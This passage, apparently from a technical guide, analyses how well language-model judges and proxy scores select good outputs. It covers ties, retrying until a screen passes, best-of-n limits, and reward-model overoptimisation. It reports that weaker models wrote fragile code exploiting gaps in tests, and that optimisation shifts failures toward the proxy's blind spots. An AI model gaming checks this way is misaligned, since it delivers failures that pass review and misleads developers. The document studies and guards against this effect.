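The overall correlation is so much higher because prompts differ from one another more than the answers to one prompt do. If a prompt asks for an obscure fact, all four answers may be poor, and both the judge and the reference will score all four low. They agree about the prompt, but this doesn't help anyone choose an answer. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, which leaves 26% and 19% within prompts. The overall correlation combines the two parts:

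overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × correlation between prompts + √(0.26 × 0.19) × correlation within prompts

The weights are 0.77 and 0.22. GPT-5's ability to rank answers to the same prompt therefore contributes 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. An otherwise identical judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random would still have an overall correlation of 0.41.

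The gap is sometimes narrower. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a scorer of software patches with an AUROC of 0.79 over all tasks and 0.75 within tasks.

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
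| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for all five, as the normal model predicts. But in another test, with GPT-5.2 as the reference, the very cheap GPT-4.1 nano had a recovery of only 2% despite a within-prompt correlation of 0.29. Landesberg suggests that choosing among four answers starts to be worthwhile at a correlation of 0.4. This is only a rough guide, since the same set of estimates puts the correlation needed for 25% recovery at 0.17, and GPT-5 fell short of 25% with 0.27. Measuring recovery directly is safer.

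The answers in the test should also be about as similar to one another as the ones the system will choose among. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although it was no better at telling good answers apart. Recalibrating the judges' scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because it does not change the order of the answers.

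### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. The reference scores tied only 16% of the time. A system choosing between tied answers can only pick at random. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the choice is 0.74, the same as without a judge.

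One remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg compared this method with separate scoring on the same 7,000 pairs. Separate scores tied on 60% of the pairs and recovered 21% of the possible gain, while direct comparison tied on 4% and recovered 61%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer, direct comparison nearly always gave a verdict, and the verdict was right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often see a difference that its scores did not express. (The pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raises the recovery figures somewhat.)

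The advantage of comparing answers directly did not carry over to choosing among four, which is harder than choosing between two. In two small tests with four answers per prompt, Landesberg had the judge compare every pair. Recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12% instead of 26% for GPT-4.1 mini and 69% instead of 80% for GPT-5. Comparing every pair also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's 80% is so far from the 21% in the main study that the figures are hard to compare. A developer should test both methods on the number of answers the system will generate.

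Averaging several scores for each answer also breaks ties, but the benefit may be small. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but improved accuracy by only three percentage points. Many ties were between answers whose differences the judge could not reliably detect.

### Retrying until an output passes

Suppose 20% of a generator's outputs are failures, and the screen has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Of 1,000 outputs, the screen passes 20 of the 200 failures and 760 of the 800 sound ones. Failures therefore make up 20 of the 780 accepted outputs, or 2.6%.

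This share is the screen's false omission rate, and it does not depend on the number of attempts. When the screen flags an output and the generator tries again, the new output comes from the same mixture, so the screen still passes 38 sound outputs for every failure. Retrying therefore lets the system answer more prompts but doesn't improve the accepted answers.

The result changes when some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the generator fails 5% of the time on four fifths of the prompts and 80% of the time on the rest, so the average is again 20%. The easy prompts usually pass on the first attempt, so the later attempts are mostly on the hard ones.

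| Attempts allowed | Prompts answered, of 1,000 equally hard | Failures among them | Failure share, equally hard prompts | Failure share, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 20 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 952 | 24 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 989 | 25 | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 26 | 2.6% | 6.4% |

When some prompts are easy and others hard, the ratio of sound answers to failures among delivered outputs falls with each attempt. It is 38 to 1 on the first attempt, about 8 to 1 after one rejection, and about 3 to 1 after two, because by then 94% of the remaining prompts are hard. If a delivered failure does four times as much harm as a sound answer does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if generation is free.

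Real prompts do vary this much. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With enough attempts, at least one answer is right for 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer gets only about 43% right. Most of the loss therefore comes from failing to choose a right answer the model has already generated.

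Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in code that models rewrite until it passes a set of tests. (Researchers call a wrong answer that passes a false positive. For a screen, it is a missed failure.) They checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, apparently because these models wrote more fragile code that exploited gaps in the original tests. Some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had. When Stroebl and colleagues weighed the harm of wrong programs against the benefit of right ones, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It was sometimes zero when a wrong program's harm exceeded a right one's benefit. The argument does not depend on these particular models, which are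 now old.

### Stricter thresholds and more samples

The developer can lower the 2.6% by making the screen stricter and accepting more retries. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall once more and *f* for the false positive rate, dividing the top and bottom of the formula for the false omission rate by 1 − *r* gives

failure share among accepted outputs = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*L*), where *L* = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *r*)

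*L* is the rate at which the screen passes sound outputs divided by the rate at which it passes failures. In the example it is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. As the threshold becomes stricter, *L* usually rises towards a limit, the ratio among the very best-scored outputs. If *L* levels off at 50, the failure share cannot fall below 0.5%.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the slope at one end of the proxy's ROC curve determines this limit. It also proves that, as *n* grows, best-of-*n* selection approaches the same failure share. If the ROC curve is concave, as it usually is, resampling until an output's score passes a threshold is at least as accurate as picking the top-scoring output for the same average number of samples.

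Their most awkward result for developers is that a verifier's accuracy with few samples is almost useless for predicting its accuracy in the limit of many samples. With few samples, accuracy depends on how well the proxy rejects clearly bad outputs, while with many it depends on how well it ranks the best ones. On one arithmetic question, different verifiers gave almost the same accuracy when choosing among up to three answers, then diverged as the number grew. On the full set of questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples but differently with more. A developer who compared them on the best of three answers might wrongly conclude that the smaller one would be good enough for choosing the best of 100.

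Adding judges to the screen doesn't necessarily lower the failure share either. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose one judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a majority of several judges accepts 95% and 40%. The majority accepts 1.06 times as many right answers and 1.33 times as many wrong ones, so a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. In Iyengar's measurements, the factor for wrong answers was larger than the factor for right ones on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

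Iyengar proposes choosing the number of samples and judge calls from a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task. On new tasks, these choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. This does not contradict Dorner and colleagues, because the method uses the pilot to measure the verifier's errors rather than simply extending an accuracy curve. But Iyengar reports that the method was no better than curve fitting at predicting the accuracy of top-score selection far beyond the pilot.

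### When more selection makes outputs worse

In the normal model, a weak proxy wastes effort but never does harm, because expected quality always rises with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, obtain a similar result for a proxy whose score is true quality plus independent noise. The part of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

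If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. But when Gao and colleagues measured the effect, true quality rose and then fell. This is overoptimisation, in which the proxy's score keeps improving while the outputs get worse.

Researchers had often observed this effect, but the cost of human ratings made it hard to measure carefully. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model (a model that scores answers) with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

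They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen outputs has moved from the generator's ordinary outputs. For best-of-*n* selection it is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* is the initial rate of improvement and *β* the rate at which overoptimisation cancels it. Both depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for example, the gold score is 0.64 for the best of 4 answers and 1.00 for the best of 100, which is close to the peak. It then falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000, barely above the score for the best of 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. For reinforcement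 learning, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) fitted better.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a generator directly on preferences between answers, without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

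Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

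√min(log *M*, *K*)

Additional optimisation therefore helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*. After that, the developer needs more labels, and adding them raises the ceiling on the gain very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but raises the ceiling by only 41%. The formula closely fitted the measurements for both selection and a form of reweighting, but it doesn't predict how far quality falls if the developer keeps optimising.

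### Why failures move to the blind spot

Optimisation can make outputs worse only if some bad outputs score higher than good ones. Dorner and colleagues prove this for best-of-*n* selection when each answer is either right or wrong. If a higher score always means that an answer is at least as likely to be right, taking more samples cannot reduce accuracy.

A few failures that the proxy overrates are enough to cause harm. Suppose that 80% of a generator's outputs are sound and score 1 on the proxy, while 19.8% are ordinary failures and score 0. The other 0.2% are failures that score 2, perhaps because they cite an invented source in confident, well-organised prose. A single random output fails 20% of the time. The highest-scoring of 4 outputs fails only 1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 100 fails 18% of the time and the highest-scoring of 1,000 fails 86% of the time. A set of 1,000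 outputs usually contains at least one of the rare failures, which is then chosen because it scores higher than any sound output.

Training has the same effect. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original generator. If it works perfectly, such training multiplies each output's original probability by *e*^(*λ* × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger *λ*. The last column of the table shows the recall of a screen that flags every output scoring below 0.5.

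| *λ* | Average score | Failure rate | Recall of a screen using the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.80 | 20% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 8.9% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 4.9% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.04 | 5.9% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.12 | 12.4% | 3% |
| 6 | 1.50 | 50.2% | Under 0.1% |

The average score rises throughout, while the failure rate falls from 20% to about 5% and then climbs past its starting point. The screen's recall drops from the start, even while the outputs are improving, because training removes the failures that the proxy detects and leaves the ones it misses. At *λ* = 3, the generator is much better than before training, but the screen catches only a fifth of its remaining failures, so a recall figure measured before training would be far too high.

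A pass-or-fail reward doesn't favour overrated failures over sound outputs, but it doesn't penalise them either. Dorner and colleagues show that as the penalty for departing from the original generator shrinks to zero, the ideal result of training matches the outputs that retrying would deliver. In the earlier example, 2.6% of those outputs would be failures. But a generator that produced only missed failures would receive the same full reward, so only the penalty favours the better generator, and real training may not find the ideal result.

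### Telling real improvement from an exploited proxy

Cheap judges can produce real gains. GPT-5 mini costs a seventh as much as GPT-5.2, and when Landesberg used it to choose answers, it recovered 52% of the possible gain, as rated by GPT-5.2. The two models come from the same company and may share preferences, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. In a test on mathematics problems, where correctness doesn't depend on preferences, a judge recovered 30%. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues compared verifiers that only return a score with verifiers that use more computation to write out their reasoning. When they combined the scores with a preference for answers that many samples agreed on, the score-only verifiers matched or beat the others for the same total computation.

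Chang and colleagues trained three models with How2Judge as the reward, which raised the models' scores on the researchers' own benchmark by more than 10 points. How2Judge also scores that benchmark, so the models could have gained points by exploiting the judge, but they showed no systematic decline on 12 standard evaluations.

To check whether a gain is real, a developer needs an evaluator that was not used in the selection or training, and preferably one that does not share the proxy's teacher. For selection, this evaluator should rate the answer the proxy selected and a randomly picked answer to the same prompt, without being told which is which. If quality follows the normal model, the mean difference over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations. That is small enough to detect the gain of 0.28 expected from selecting the best of 4 answers with a proxy whose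 correlation with quality is 0.27. For training, the evaluator can compare answers from before and after training in the same way.

The developer should make this comparison at several values of *n* or several points during training, because a single comparison could come after the benefit has peaked.

| Check | Real improvement | Exploited proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rating as optimisation increases | Rises, then levels off | Falls while the proxy's score still rises |
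| Highest-scoring outputs, read by people | Better than those with middling scores | Worse, often with a feature in common |
| Tasks that the proxy did not score | Steady or better | Often worse |
| Length and style at the same independent rating | Little change | A marked shift towards what the proxy overrates |

If the independent rating starts to fall, the developer can go back to the *n* or the training checkpoint where it peaked. Adding the newly discovered failures to the proxy's training set and optimising again may help, but the improved proxy will miss other failures, so the developer has to repeat the checks.

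Whether or not the gain is real, the developer should screen the new generator's outputs with a different proxy from the one used in training, and measure the new screen's recall on a fresh random sample. In the last example, the generator at *λ* = 2 produced a quarter as many failures as the original, but the failures that got past the old screen rose from 0.2% of all outputs before training to 1.8% after.
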